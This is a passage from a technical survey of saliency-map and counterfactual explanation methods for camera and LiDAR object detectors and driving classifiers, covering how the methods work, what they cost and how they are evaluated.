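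5. It multiplies each mask by that similarity and adds up the results. The sum is the saliency map.

The similarity between the target $t$ and a proposal $j$ is a product of three factors:

$$s(t, j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second factor compares the lists of class probabilities $P$, and $O_j$ is the objectness of the proposal. Suppose the target is a pedestrian in a box 45 pixels wide. With one mask, the best proposal is the same size but sits 5 pixels to the side, so the IoU is 40/50 = 0.8. Its class probabilities are 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "cyclist", which makes the class similarity about 0.9. With an objectness of 0.95, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68. Another mask hides the pedestrian's upper body, and the best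 remaining proposal scores 0.10, so the first mask counts nearly seven times as much in the sum.

Because the factors are multiplied, a box scores low if either its location or its class is wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues leave out the objectness factor for detectors that have no separate objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN.

A pixel is bright if the detector tends to find the target when that pixel is visible. This brightness is an average over random masks, so it contains noise, which appears as speckles in the background. A finer grid requires more masks because each cell covers less of the object and has a smaller effect, while the noise stays about the same.

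Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on a detector with a planted fault. They put a coloured dot on an upper corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On normal images, its accuracy for those two classes fell by about 11% and 13%. When they moved the dot away from a hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant on empty background, and the D-RISE map for that false box highlighted the dot. The average map over all hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner, which might have alerted an engineer who did not know about the dot. This is good evidence that D-RISE can reveal a compact, conspicuous cue, but many cues in traffic are more diffuse.

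### ODAM: one gradient map per box

Gradients can also explain a single box if the software does not average them over the whole image. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keep a separate weight for each location:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \Phi\Bigl(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Bigr) \circ A^k\Bigr)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $\Phi$ slightly blurs the gradient to reduce noise, and $\circ$ is cell-by-cell multiplication. $Y$ can be any number the detector predicts for the box, such as its class score or one of its four coordinates, so an engineer can compute one map for the "pedestrian" score and another for the left edge of the same box. In the examples Zhao and Chan examined, class scores depended mostly on the middle of an object, and coordinates on its outer parts.

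ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per box, whereas D-RISE took about three minutes per image with the same detector. Zhao and Chan used two common tests to compare how well the maps identify the pixels that matter. Deletion removes pixels in order of their brightness in the map and measures how fast the detector's confidence falls. Insertion adds them to an empty image in the same order. ODAM did clearly better on insertion (50.3 against 43.4), but the two methods scored almost the same on deletion, where lower is better (72.7 for ODAM and 73.4 for D-RISE).

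The methods differed most in crowds. When Zhao and Chan showed people a map and asked which person in a crowd the detector had found, they answered correctly 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. ODAM's maps can therefore help an engineer who wants to know which of several overlapping pedestrians a box belongs to. A tidier map is not necessarily more faithful, though. When Zhao and Chan retrained detectors to make the maps for neighbouring objects overlap less, the maps did slightly worse on deletion and insertion. They attribute this to context, because a map confined to one object leaves out any surroundings that the detector used.

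### VX-CODE: scoring patches together

D-RISE and ODAM give each pixel its own score. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, argue that such scores miss combined effects. The interaction of two parts is their joint effect minus their separate effects. For the pedestrian's head and legs in the earlier masking example, it is 0.80 − 0.60 − 0.50 = −0.30, which is negative because their contributions overlap. Interactions can also be positive. If a detector needs both wheels to predict the width of a bicycle's box, either wheel alone might add 0.05 and the two together 0.60, giving an interaction of 0.50.

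VX-CODE divides the image into patches and starts with all of them hidden. It tries each patch and keeps the one that brings the detector's output closest to the target box, using D-RISE's similarity measure without the objectness term. It then tries each remaining patch together with those already kept, which favours patches that complete what is visible over patches that repeat it. A second version starts from the full image and removes the patches whose absence lowers the similarity most. Adding patches one at a time can still fail on a bicycle, since neither wheel helps much on its own, so VX-CODE can also test patches in pairs or threes.

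Yamauchi and colleagues also planted a fault, by placing a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box in 70% of their training images. For one aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker, whereas D-RISE highlighted only the marker. In another image, a normally trained detector had labelled a dog as a bird. VX-CODE's map included the sky, while ODAM's covered only the dog's body. An engineer using ODAM's map might have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

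VX-CODE also did much better on deletion and insertion in most comparisons. With the transformer detector DETR on everyday photographs, it scored 0.90 on insertion, against 0.84 for D-RISE and 0.66 for ODAM. But this comparison favours VX-CODE, which picks its patches by maximising the same quantity that the insertion test measures. Yamauchi and colleagues also used the adding version for the insertion test and the removing version for the deletion test, while each competing method used a single map for both. The planted marker is better evidence because the researchers knew part of the right answer in advance.

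### A comparison on driving images

The tests so far used everyday photographs, in which objects are often large and central. *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods* (Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient and masking methods on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, and used the photo collection Pascal VOC as a check. KITTI images contain 6.9 objects on average, compared with 2.8 in Pascal VOC, and the average object covers only a quarter as much area.

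The study used versions of Faster R-CNN with 50 and 101 convolutional layers, one version trained only to place boxes, and a YOLO detector. Gradient methods need a single number to explain a box's position, so the study used either the length or the slope of the box's diagonal. For D-RISE, it changed the masks so that fewer would hide a small object completely, and matched boxes either by position alone or by position and class.

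They scored the maps with the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map lies inside the box:

| Method on KITTI | Pointing game score |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76 |
| D-RISE, position only | 0.75 |
| D-RISE, position and class | 0.72 |
| D-RISE on YOLO (different test images) | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM, best version | 0.44 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It came first, but its maps consist of scattered dots, which Nogueira and colleagues found close to useless for a human reader. They recommend D-RISE when computing time is not a constraint.

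The recommendation is reasonable, but it is based mostly on how the maps look. The pointing game cannot establish whether it is right, because it penalises a map that correctly shows reliance on an object's surroundings, as does the ImageNet box test of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's poor result fits Zhao and Chan's diagnosis that averaging loses the location. Nogueira and colleagues did not test ODAM, which was designed to correct this problem, so their results are weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

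### Removing LiDAR points

A saliency map for a LiDAR detector gives each point in the cloud a score. Masking is more natural for point clouds than for photographs, because points are routinely missing where one object hides part of another. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) uses masking to build a counterpart of D-RISE for 3D detectors.

The main difficulty is that laser beams spread apart as they travel, so the number of points on a surface of fixed size falls with the square of the distance. A car at 40 metres gets about a quarter of the points it would get at 20. If the software removed the same share of points at every distance, the detector would find nearby cars almost every time and distant ones almost never, so the results would not show which points mattered for either.

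OccAM therefore divides space into cubes of 20 centimetres and keeps or removes all the points in a cube together. The probability of keeping a cube at distance $r$ is

$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

where $\rho(r)$ describes how densely occupied cubes are packed at that distance, on average over the dataset. Schinagl and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that 15% of the cubes survive at 25 metres. A car at 10 metres fills about four times as many cubes as one at 50 metres, so the software keeps a much larger share of the distant car. Before each run it also rotates and shifts the grid at random. Two neighbouring points then fall into different cubes some of the time, and over many runs they get separate scores.

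The software then compares the new boxes with the original one. A box of another class, or one that does not touch the original, scores zero. Otherwise the similarity is a product of four numbers: the new confidence, one minus the distance between the centres in metres, the overlap of the two boxes after lining them up, and one minus the difference in direction in radians. (The distance and direction terms cannot fall below zero.) If the confidence is 0.8, the centre has moved 20 centimetres, the sizes overlap by 0.9 and the direction is off by 0.1 radians, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52. The score of point $j$ is its average similarity $S_i$ over the runs in which the point was present:

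$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, \omega_{ij}}{\sum_i \omega_{ij}}$$

with $\omega_{ij} = 1$ if run $i$ included the point and 0 if not.

The maps showed that PointPillars, a fast LiDAR detector, relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect laser light strongly, and on roof rails and the posts between the windows to detect cars. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most. The maps also suggested causes for false detections. PointPillars had reported a rubbish container as a vehicle, apparently because the container's upper rear edge resembled a roof rail. In another false detection, of a trailer, the licence plate was the most important part.

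The detector also placed boxes around some cars even though the boxes contained no LiDAR points. The map for these boxes highlighted the ground around an empty patch, roughly the gap a car leaves in the point cloud when it blocks the laser. In a separate check, Schinagl and colleagues deleted all points inside the detected boxes, and the detector's confidence did not drop to zero. A LiDAR detector can therefore use an object's surroundings as evidence, just as a camera detector can. This may help it detect hidden cars, but could also make it report a car that isn't there when something else leaves a similar gap.

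SECOND, another LiDAR detector, relied less on licence plates than PointPillars did. When Schinagl and colleagues trained PointPillars without data on reflected brightness, it relied more on the edges of cars, as SECOND did. An engineer who learned from the maps that PointPillars relied on licence plates could test it on cars with dirty or missing plates.

*FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the thousands of runs with a calculation on the detector's internal features. It breaks the features down into 64 recurring patterns and adds up how strongly each location expresses them. It then multiplies the result by the size of the gradient for one chosen box and spreads the values from the coarse internal grid to the individual points. On KITTI, the point rated most important fell inside the object's true box in 99% of cases, compared with 95% for OccAM. On Waymo's larger point clouds,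 the figures were 98% and 69%. Liu and colleagues think random removal samples a large cloud too thinly, which would explain why OccAM's maps on Waymo had many bright points in the background.

FFAM and OccAM both show that the head and shoulders matter most for detecting pedestrians. OccAM removes points while FFAM uses gradients, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Their results for cars are less consistent. FFAM's maps for SECOND emphasise the four corners, while OccAM's maps also showed the roof to be important. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) adapts Integrated Gradients to add up the maps from many scenes into one map per class.

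Liu and colleagues also averaged the maps separately for correct and false detections, and the two averages looked alike. The detector had apparently found a familiar pattern in both cases. A false pedestrian detection can therefore have a sensible map, bright where the head and shoulders would be. Point density was a better clue, since false detections had only about a third as many points as correct ones in the same volume.

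### Several cameras and combined sensors

Many newer detectors use transformers, networks in which attention weights control how much information flows from each part of the input. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studies SpatialDETR, which finds objects in the images of six cameras around a car. The network starts with a set of queries, each of which ends up describing one object or nothing. In each of six layers, every query gathers information from all six images. The attention weights for a query therefore form a map of where its information came from, and reading them out takes little extra computation.

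Each layer concentrated on a different part of an object. For pedestrians, most of the weight fell on the lower torso and legs, unlike in the LiDAR detectors. A map from the last layer alone would leave out much of this, so Beemelmanns and colleagues combined the layers by taking the highest weight across them. They masked the image pixels that were brightest in each map and measured the detector's score on the driving dataset nuScenes. The score fell faster with the combined map than with the last layer's map, and about as fast as with an adapted Grad-CAM. Kim and Canny had found that about three in five highly attended regions had no effect on steering. The masking test addresses that concern only on average, because it measures the score over a whole dataset and not a region's effect on one box.

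The weights also show how much each camera contributed when an object appears where two images overlap. Beemelmanns and colleagues planned to extend this to LiDAR, so that an engineer could trace a detection back to a sensor. Detectors that combine sensors often merge the sensors' features in a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. A saliency map drawn on that grid does not show which sensor supplied the information. It also has no height, so it cannot separate a pedestrian's head from the feet, which is why Liu and colleagues used three-dimensional features from an earlier stage.

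*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) recorded which sensor had detected each of 400,000 labelled objects in three driving datasets, then used Shapley values, separately for each range of distance, to work out which properties of an object made the difference. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were detected only by the camera, nearly six times the share for trucks. Such cases were most common between 10 and 30 metres from the car, where designers usually trust LiDAR more. Detection depended more on LiDAR for objects behind the car than for objects in front. Engineers can use these patterns across many objects to decide where to test a combined detector, but the patterns do not explain why it reported one particular cone, because the Shapley values describe a model of the detection records and not the detector itself.

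### What the maps cost

The reported times come from different graphics processors, so only the large differences mean much:

| Method | Access needed | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | Weights and features | About 2 milliseconds per box |
| OccAM, 3,000 runs | Outputs only | 50 seconds per point cloud, all boxes |
| D-RISE, 5,000 runs | Outputs only | 70 to 170 seconds per image, all boxes |
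| VX-CODE, patches in pairs | Outputs only | 96 to 768 seconds per box |

VX-CODE is slowest because it repeats its search for every box, whereas D-RISE and OccAM can reuse the same detector runs for all boxes. With 100 patches, adding them one at a time takes 5,050 runs, and adding them in pairs takes almost 85,000. VX-CODE gets down to 96 seconds by testing only the most promising pairs and returning to single patches after the first tenth of the image.

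An hour of driving at ten frames per second gives 36,000 images. D-RISE takes 70 seconds per image, so it would need 29 days on one processor to process them all, while ODAM would need about eight minutes for seven boxes per image. Newer hardware and parallel computing reduce these times, and OccAM already gives a rough map after 300 runs, which take six seconds. Still, none of the masking methods can run on every frame in a moving car, so they are better suited to an engineer who has already picked out a few dozen suspicious frames.

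### Objects the detector missed

Missed objects are the most dangerous errors, but most saliency methods need a predicted box and so can't be applied to them directly. Beemelmanns and colleagues compute maps only for queries that exceed the detection threshold. ODAM needs a prediction to trace the gradient back from, though an engineer could give it a proposal that the detector had discarded, if there is one near the missed object.

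D-RISE can be used even without such a proposal, because the user can specify the target. An engineer draws the missing box and labels it "pedestrian", and the software measures how closely the proposals on each masked image resemble it. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map highlighted the straps. They took this to suggest that the network had picked up relevant features but lost the object at a later stage, perhaps when it removed duplicate detections. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features.

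Both readings need checking. The most similar proposal may belong to a different object. If a detector finds one pedestrian but misses a second standing partly behind the first, the first pedestrian's box may overlap the missing box by 0.4. With the right class and an objectness of 0.95, its similarity is 0.38, and the map would then largely explain the detection of the first pedestrian. Colours can also mislead, because software that stretches the similarities over the full colour range will produce a bright region even if they all lie between 0.01 and 0.02. An engineer should therefore look at the raw values as well. Searching the list of discarded proposals for the object is a quicker way to find out whether it was lost at a late stage.

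A map may also fail to show why the detector missed something, for example when fog or low sun affected the whole image. For LiDAR, OccAM compares final detections, so if the detector does not report the object in any of the 3,000 runs, every similarity is zero and so is every point's score.

Explaining a missed detection this way requires knowing that an object was there. A dataset's labels provide this information, and in unlabelled recordings from ordinary driving, another sensor sometimes can. If the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian and the camera detector doesn't, an engineer can project the LiDAR box onto the camera image and use it as the target for D-RISE. If both detectors miss the pedestrian, there is no box to project.

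## Counterfactual explanations of driving scenes

Saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, while a counterfactual explanation uses an altered image to show what would have to be different for the output to change, such as the colour of a traffic light. Accident investigators ask similar questions, such as whether the car would have braked if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat, or if a parked van had not blocked half the view. Anyone with access to the network can check a counterfactual by running the network on the altered image. In principle, counterfactuals can also explain missed objects, which most saliency methods can't. If brightening a missed pedestrian's coat is enough for the detector to report the pedestrian, poor contrast probably caused the miss.

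### The objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave counterfactual explanations their usual mathematical form in 2017, with decisions such as credit scoring in mind. In the notation of Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the software looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x'), y'\bigr) + D(x', x)$$

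Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the network, and $y'$ is the output the user has chosen, such as Go. The first term is large when the network's output is far from $y'$. The second, $D$, measures how much the input has changed. The user sets $\lambda$, and a higher value allows larger changes to reach the chosen output.

This is often enough for a table of numbers. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €5,000 higher. For a street image, $x'$ also has to look like a scene that a camera could have recorded.

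### Why changing the pixels directly fails

The obvious way to minimise the formula is to adjust all the pixels a little at a time, in whatever direction moves the output towards Go. This goes wrong because an image has so many pixels. Take a simplified network whose Stop score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values between 0 and 1, where every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. It gives Stop when the score is above zero. Now lower each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and raise each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. One pixel changes the score by only 0.00001, but they all push in the same direction, so the score falls by

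$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 10$$

The score changes from 5 to −5, which turns a clear Stop into a clear Go. Nobody would see the difference, since 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

People would understand a change such as repainting a traffic light. If the light covers 800 pixels, repainting it can move the score by at most 800 × 0.001 = 0.8, even if every pixel goes from black to white or back. When $D$ is the sum of the squared changes, it is up to 800 for the repainted light and 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100 for the invisible noise. The search will therefore return the noise, which changes the score more and has a smaller $D$.

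An adversarial example is an input with a small change that flips the output for no visible reason. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but close to any one image they behave enough like one for such a change to flip their output. Oueslati and colleagues note that an adversarial example meets both conditions of the formula, since the output changes and the input hardly does. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They say the two differ in meaning, because a person can understand "the light turned green" as a reason but not a million tiny brightness changes.

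All the methods below restrict the search to changes that people can recognise, and they differ mainly in which changes they allow.

### Removing whole objects

The simplest restriction is to remove one object at a time. This is easiest when the network's input is already a list or drawing of objects. ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Waymo's researchers presented in 2018, receives drawn maps of the scene from above and outputs a path. The maps show the road, the traffic lights and signs, and boxes for other road users. The researchers could remove a stop sign or a vehicle by not drawing it, and the result was still a normal input. Without the stop signs, the network drove on where it had stopped before. This is good evidence that it had stopped because of the signs and not, for example, because cars usually slow down at junctions. But the test covers only planning, not the separate perception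 system that has to find the signs.

Li, Chan and Chen trained a network on camera video of human driving from a Honda research dataset to predict whether the driver would stop or go. When the network predicts Stop, their software blanks out one road user at a time in all the frames and runs the network again. They treat the object whose removal raises the Go score most as the cause of the stop. In one example, removing a pedestrian changed the prediction from Stop to Go. Atakishiyev and colleagues class this method as a counterfactual intervention. It explains the driver's behaviour only as far as the network imitates the driver correctly, so a mistake could come from either the network or the removal.

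Removing objects one by one, like masking image regions one at a time, can miss overlapping causes, such as two pedestrians crossing together. Removal also cannot show whether a traffic light's colour was decisive, because it takes away the whole light.

### STEEX and OCTET

To change colours or positions, the software needs a way to redraw the scene. An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. If the search changes the latent code instead of the pixels, every candidate comes out of the generator and so looks more or less like a street. With $G$ as the generator and $z$ as the code, the objective becomes

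$$\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}}\bigl(M(G(z)), y\bigr) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(z, z^I)$$

where $M$ is the network to be explained, $y$ the chosen output, and $z^I$ the code that reproduces the original image.

Jacob and colleagues built STEEX on a generator that draws a scene from a layout and a set of codes. The layout assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree, and each class has a code that describes what it looks like. STEEX estimates the layout and codes from the photograph, then keeps the layout fixed and searches over the codes. The user can restrict the search to certain classes, for example to ask how the traffic lights alone would have to change.

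STEEX was applied to a classifier that outputs "Move Forward" or "Stop/Slow down" and was trained on BDD-OIA. This dataset extends the large driving dataset BDD100K and contains 20,000 scenes labelled with the possible actions. STEEX flipped the classifier's output in 99.5% of cases. Because STEEX keeps the scene's layout fixed, it can't remove a pedestrian or move a car. It also can't repaint just one car, since all the cars in a picture share one code.

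Objects can also move in a method by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*. Its generator describes a scene as 40 "blobs". Each blob has a position, size, shape and angle, along with a list of numbers for its appearance, and nobody has to label the objects in the training images. In a well-trained generator, each blob corresponds to a distinct element of the scene. The distance term adds up the changes blob by blob:

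$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{k=1}^{40} \|\phi_k - \phi_k^q\|_1 + \|\psi_k - \psi_k^q\|_1$$

where $\phi_k$ stands for the geometry of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ for its appearance, and $q$ marks the values for the original photograph. Adding absolute values, rather than squares, favours changing a few blobs and leaving the rest exactly as they were.

Before the search begins, the software has to find blobs that reproduce the photograph, and the reproduction is never perfect. If it left out a distant traffic light, for example, the explained network's output might change before any deliberate edit. Zemni and colleagues therefore also require the network's internal features for the reproduction to be similar to those for the photograph.

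Zemni and colleagues explained DenseNet121, a common image classifier, which was trained on BDD-OIA to predict whether a car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. In one scene it predicted that turning left was possible. OCTET found that the prediction changed if the cars parked on the left stood closer. When the user restricted the search to one yellow car, moving that car to the left was enough to change the prediction. Adding a double line was enough when the search was restricted to the road. STEEX could not have found the first two changes, because they alter the layout. In a user study, Zemni and colleagues also found that counterfactuals helped people anticipate a network's failures.

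### Letting a saliency map choose where to edit

A user who restricts the search to the traffic lights may miss a smaller change somewhere else. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, let a saliency map choose the region instead. They compute a Grad-CAM map $s$ of the explained network, with values near 1 where the image mattered, and train a generator with a penalty for changes elsewhere:

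$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} = \|(x - x') \odot (1 - s)\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so a change in a bright region of the map costs little.

SAFE was tested on a ResNet50 image classifier trained on BDD-OIA to choose between moving forward and stopping. It flipped the classifier's output in 93.8% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the same type of generator without the saliency map. SAFE also changed a smaller area of the image. In one picture, it made the vehicle in front fade away, and the output changed from Stop to Go.

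Another example is harder to interpret. To turn Stop into Go, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to focus on relevant features. It may have, but because SAFE made all three changes together, the example doesn't show which were needed to change the output. An engineer would have to undo them one at a time to find out. SAFE also inherits the weaknesses of Grad-CAM. If the saliency map is dark over the region that mattered, the generator learns not to change that region.

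Samadi and colleagues report that their images are much more realistic than those of STEEX and OCTET. But they took the numbers for STEEX and OCTET from earlier publications, and their own images were half as wide and half as high. Many flaws don't show in small images, so the comparison is weak evidence that their method produces more realistic ones.

### Diffusion methods

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can create a picture by cleaning up pure noise step by step. To make a counterfactual, the software adds enough noise to the photograph to erase details but not the overall scene, then steers the clean-up towards the chosen output.

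The 2022 method DiME uses the gradients of the explained network to guide image generation. Because that network was trained on clean images, its output on noisy ones is unreliable. DiME therefore computes a clean version of the image at every step, and Oueslati and colleagues put the total at around 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an adversarial attack and make its result visible. Their method, ACE, works as follows:

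1. The software adds a little noise to the image and removes it again with the diffusion model. This wipes out the fine patterns that adversarial examples depend on.
2. It runs the explained network on the cleaned image and computes how each pixel of the image before cleaning would affect the result.
3. It adjusts those pixels with a standard adversarial attack, and repeats the first three steps 50 times. Invisible noise would not survive the cleaning, so the attack has to make changes that do, and these are usually visible.
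4. It marks the areas that changed most, restores the rest of the photograph, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) is a faster version of DiME. It estimates the clean picture in a single step. On driving images, it allows changes only around the 10% of pixels where the explained network's gradient is largest, and it reselects these pixels at every step. In a speed test on photographs of faces, it was more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

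Guo and colleagues compared several methods on BDD100K images and the two outputs "forward" and "slow down":

| Method | Output flipped | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | not reported |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.94 | 11.40 |
| ACE (best version) | 99.9% | 1.02 | 6.25 |
| TiME | 81.8% | 51.5 | 76.18 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 3.19 | 7.85 |

FID and sFID measure realism, and lower scores are better. TiME steers a text-to-image model and treats the network it explains as a black box, which probably contributes to its weaker results. ACE has the best realism scores, but Guo and colleagues found that MaskDiME changed the colour of traffic lights more effectively in their examples.

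Some of the newest methods have no published results on driving scenes. Oueslati and colleagues built a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch a concept on and see the picture change. Concepts such as "wet road" or "red light" would be attractive for street scenes, but they tested the method only on faces. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals about three times as fast as MaskDiME by editing at one fixed noise level, and was tested on faces and chest X-rays.

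### How researchers measure success

The share of counterfactuals that flip the output is the easiest property to measure, and the best methods for driving scenes now reach 100%. This share depends partly on the weight $\lambda$, and it ranged from 44% to 100% when Zemni and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for OCTET and STEEX. Flipping more outputs generally requires larger changes.

FID measures realism for a whole set of images by passing real and generated images through a standard image network and comparing the statistics of the resulting features. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out that FID gives too good a score to any method that copies most of the photograph, because the untouched pixels dominate the result. They proposed sFID, which splits the photographs into two halves, generates counterfactuals for one half and compares them with the other. On BDD-OIA, ACE scored 2.09 on FID and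 22.13 on sFID. Part of that increase arises because the two halves show different streets, so sFID is mainly useful for comparing methods. The gap between DiME and ACE also looks much smaller on sFID, where DiME scored 26.06 and ACE scored 22.13.

A counterfactual is sparse if it changes only a few things. For faces, researchers count altered attributes such as glasses or a beard. The driving comparisons measure the overall similarity between the original and counterfactual images instead of counting changes, so a counterfactual that changes one car can get the same score as one that slightly changes five.

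None of these numbers shows that an explanation is correct. An adversarial example flips the output and is almost identical to the original photograph, so it would probably score well on every measure in the table. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has annotated the correct counterfactual for any image, which makes it difficult to check whether a method has found the actual cause.

Jeanneret and colleagues tried a more convincing check with a face classifier. Their counterfactuals suggested that frowning led the classifier to label people as old, and that high cheekbones and red cheeks led it to label them as smiling. They then photographed a person before and after a frown, and the classification changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. Engineers could test a driving network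 the same way on a test track, by moving a real parked car to where the counterfactual places it. This would show whether the visible change affects the network's output, regardless of what else the generator changed in the image.

### Several valid answers

One image can have many counterfactuals, and they may seem to contradict each other. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to its Stop score for a red light and 0.5 for a pedestrian at the kerb, and outputs Stop if the total is above 0.8. With both present, the total is 1.1. Turning the light green reduces it to 0.5, and erasing the pedestrian reduces it to 0.6, so either change alone switches the output to Go. An engineer who saw only the image with the green light might conclude that the network ignores pedestrians, and one who saw only the other image might conclude that it ignores traffic lights. If the threshold were 0.4, neither change would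 be enough alone, so the smallest counterfactual would include both.

Engineers should ask for several counterfactuals instead of just one. STEEX and OCTET support this because the user can direct the search at the lights first and then at the cars. Rerunning a diffusion method with different random noise is less useful. Guo and colleagues did this on faces and measured how much the results differed. DiME scored 0.214 on their scale, MaskDiME 0.040 and ACE 0.017. They argue that DiME's variety comes largely from irrelevant changes to the background. But a method that returns nearly the same picture every time won't show engineers the alternatives.

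### Changes that come from the generator

The generator's own training images affect the explanation. Oueslati and colleagues showed this by asking for beards on women's faces, which are very rare in their dataset. An older diffusion method drew the beards, often unconvincingly, and flipped the output in 75% of cases. Their own method kept to the combinations in the data and left the faces mostly unchanged, so it flipped the output in only 1.3%. They present this as respect for the data, which is reasonable if the aim is a plausible photograph. It is a drawback for finding faults, because engineers often need to test the rare combinations.

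The same could happen in traffic. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, a generator that adds a pedestrian may add some stripes as well. The network's output then changes from Go to Stop, and the engineer attributes the change to the pedestrian, though the stripes may have caused it. A generator trained on very few images of snowploughs can't show that a snowplough would have changed the output.

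The final test runs the altered picture through the real network, regardless of how the picture was produced. The result shows how the network responds to the whole picture, but not whether the visible change caused that response, because a search that uses the network's gradients may also leave invisible noise in the same area. An engineer can check this by copying the visible change into the original photograph by hand and running the network again.

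### When the light changes but the traffic does not

Objects in a street scene depend on each other. When a traffic light turns red, the cars in front brake, their brake lights come on, and the traffic on the other road starts to move. A counterfactual that changes only the traffic light shows a scene that hardly ever occurs, so the network may react to the mismatch between the light and the traffic. Changing the traffic as well makes the scene more realistic, but the counterfactual then no longer shows whether the network used the traffic light or the brake lights.

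Which version is better depends on the question. To find out whether a network reads traffic lights, an engineer should change only the lamp, much as NVIDIA's engineers moved only the salient pixels when they tested PilotNet. If the output stays the same, the network may be following the other cars, which would be dangerous when the road ahead is empty. An investigator who wants to know how the car would have behaved if the light had been red needs to change the other cars' brake lights too, but none of the methods above predicts how other road users would respond.

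### The networks explained so far are simple

The classifiers in these experiments are much simpler than the software in a car. They take one still image of at most 512 by 256 pixels, without the car's speed or the previous frames, and give one or a few yes-or-no answers. The labels also have little to do with control. In BDD-OIA, "Stop" means that the car could stop, so "Stop" and "Move Forward" can both be correct for the same image.

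A planner that receives video from several cameras and outputs a path is harder to explain. The altered scene has to look consistent from every camera and in every frame, and the user has to decide what counts as a different path. A shift of 10 centimetres is probably trivial, but a metre may not be. Detectors raise a similar problem because the user has to choose among many boxes. Zemni and colleagues extended OCTET to a segmentation network, so the approach isn't limited to classifiers. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) instead uses a distilled copy of the network. Still, a 100% flip rate on a Stop or Go classifier is weak evidence that the same method would work on a full driving system.

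### What if the car had acted differently?

Investigators may also want to know whether braking a second earlier would have prevented a collision. This question is about events rather than the network's reasons, but some developers say that driving world models can answer it. A driving world model is a network that takes recent video from a car's camera and a path for the car to follow, and generates the video the camera would record next. The papers on two such models, Vista and Drive-WM, describe the models' output for alternative manoeuvres as counterfactual, and Waymo has demonstrated a version of a recorded drive in which the car takes a different route.

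Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual procedure answers a different question. Suppose a red car came out of a side street just after the moment at which the alternative path begins. The investigator wants to see what would have happened with that red car. The world model receives only the video from before it appeared, so it has no reason to include it. Formally, the two predictions are

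$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+) \quad \text{and} \quad p(Y \mid H, a')$$

where $H$ is the shared history, $a'$ the alternative action, $Y$ the video that follows, and $F^+$ the recording of what really happened next. A counterfactual needs $F^+$, and the usual procedure leaves it out.

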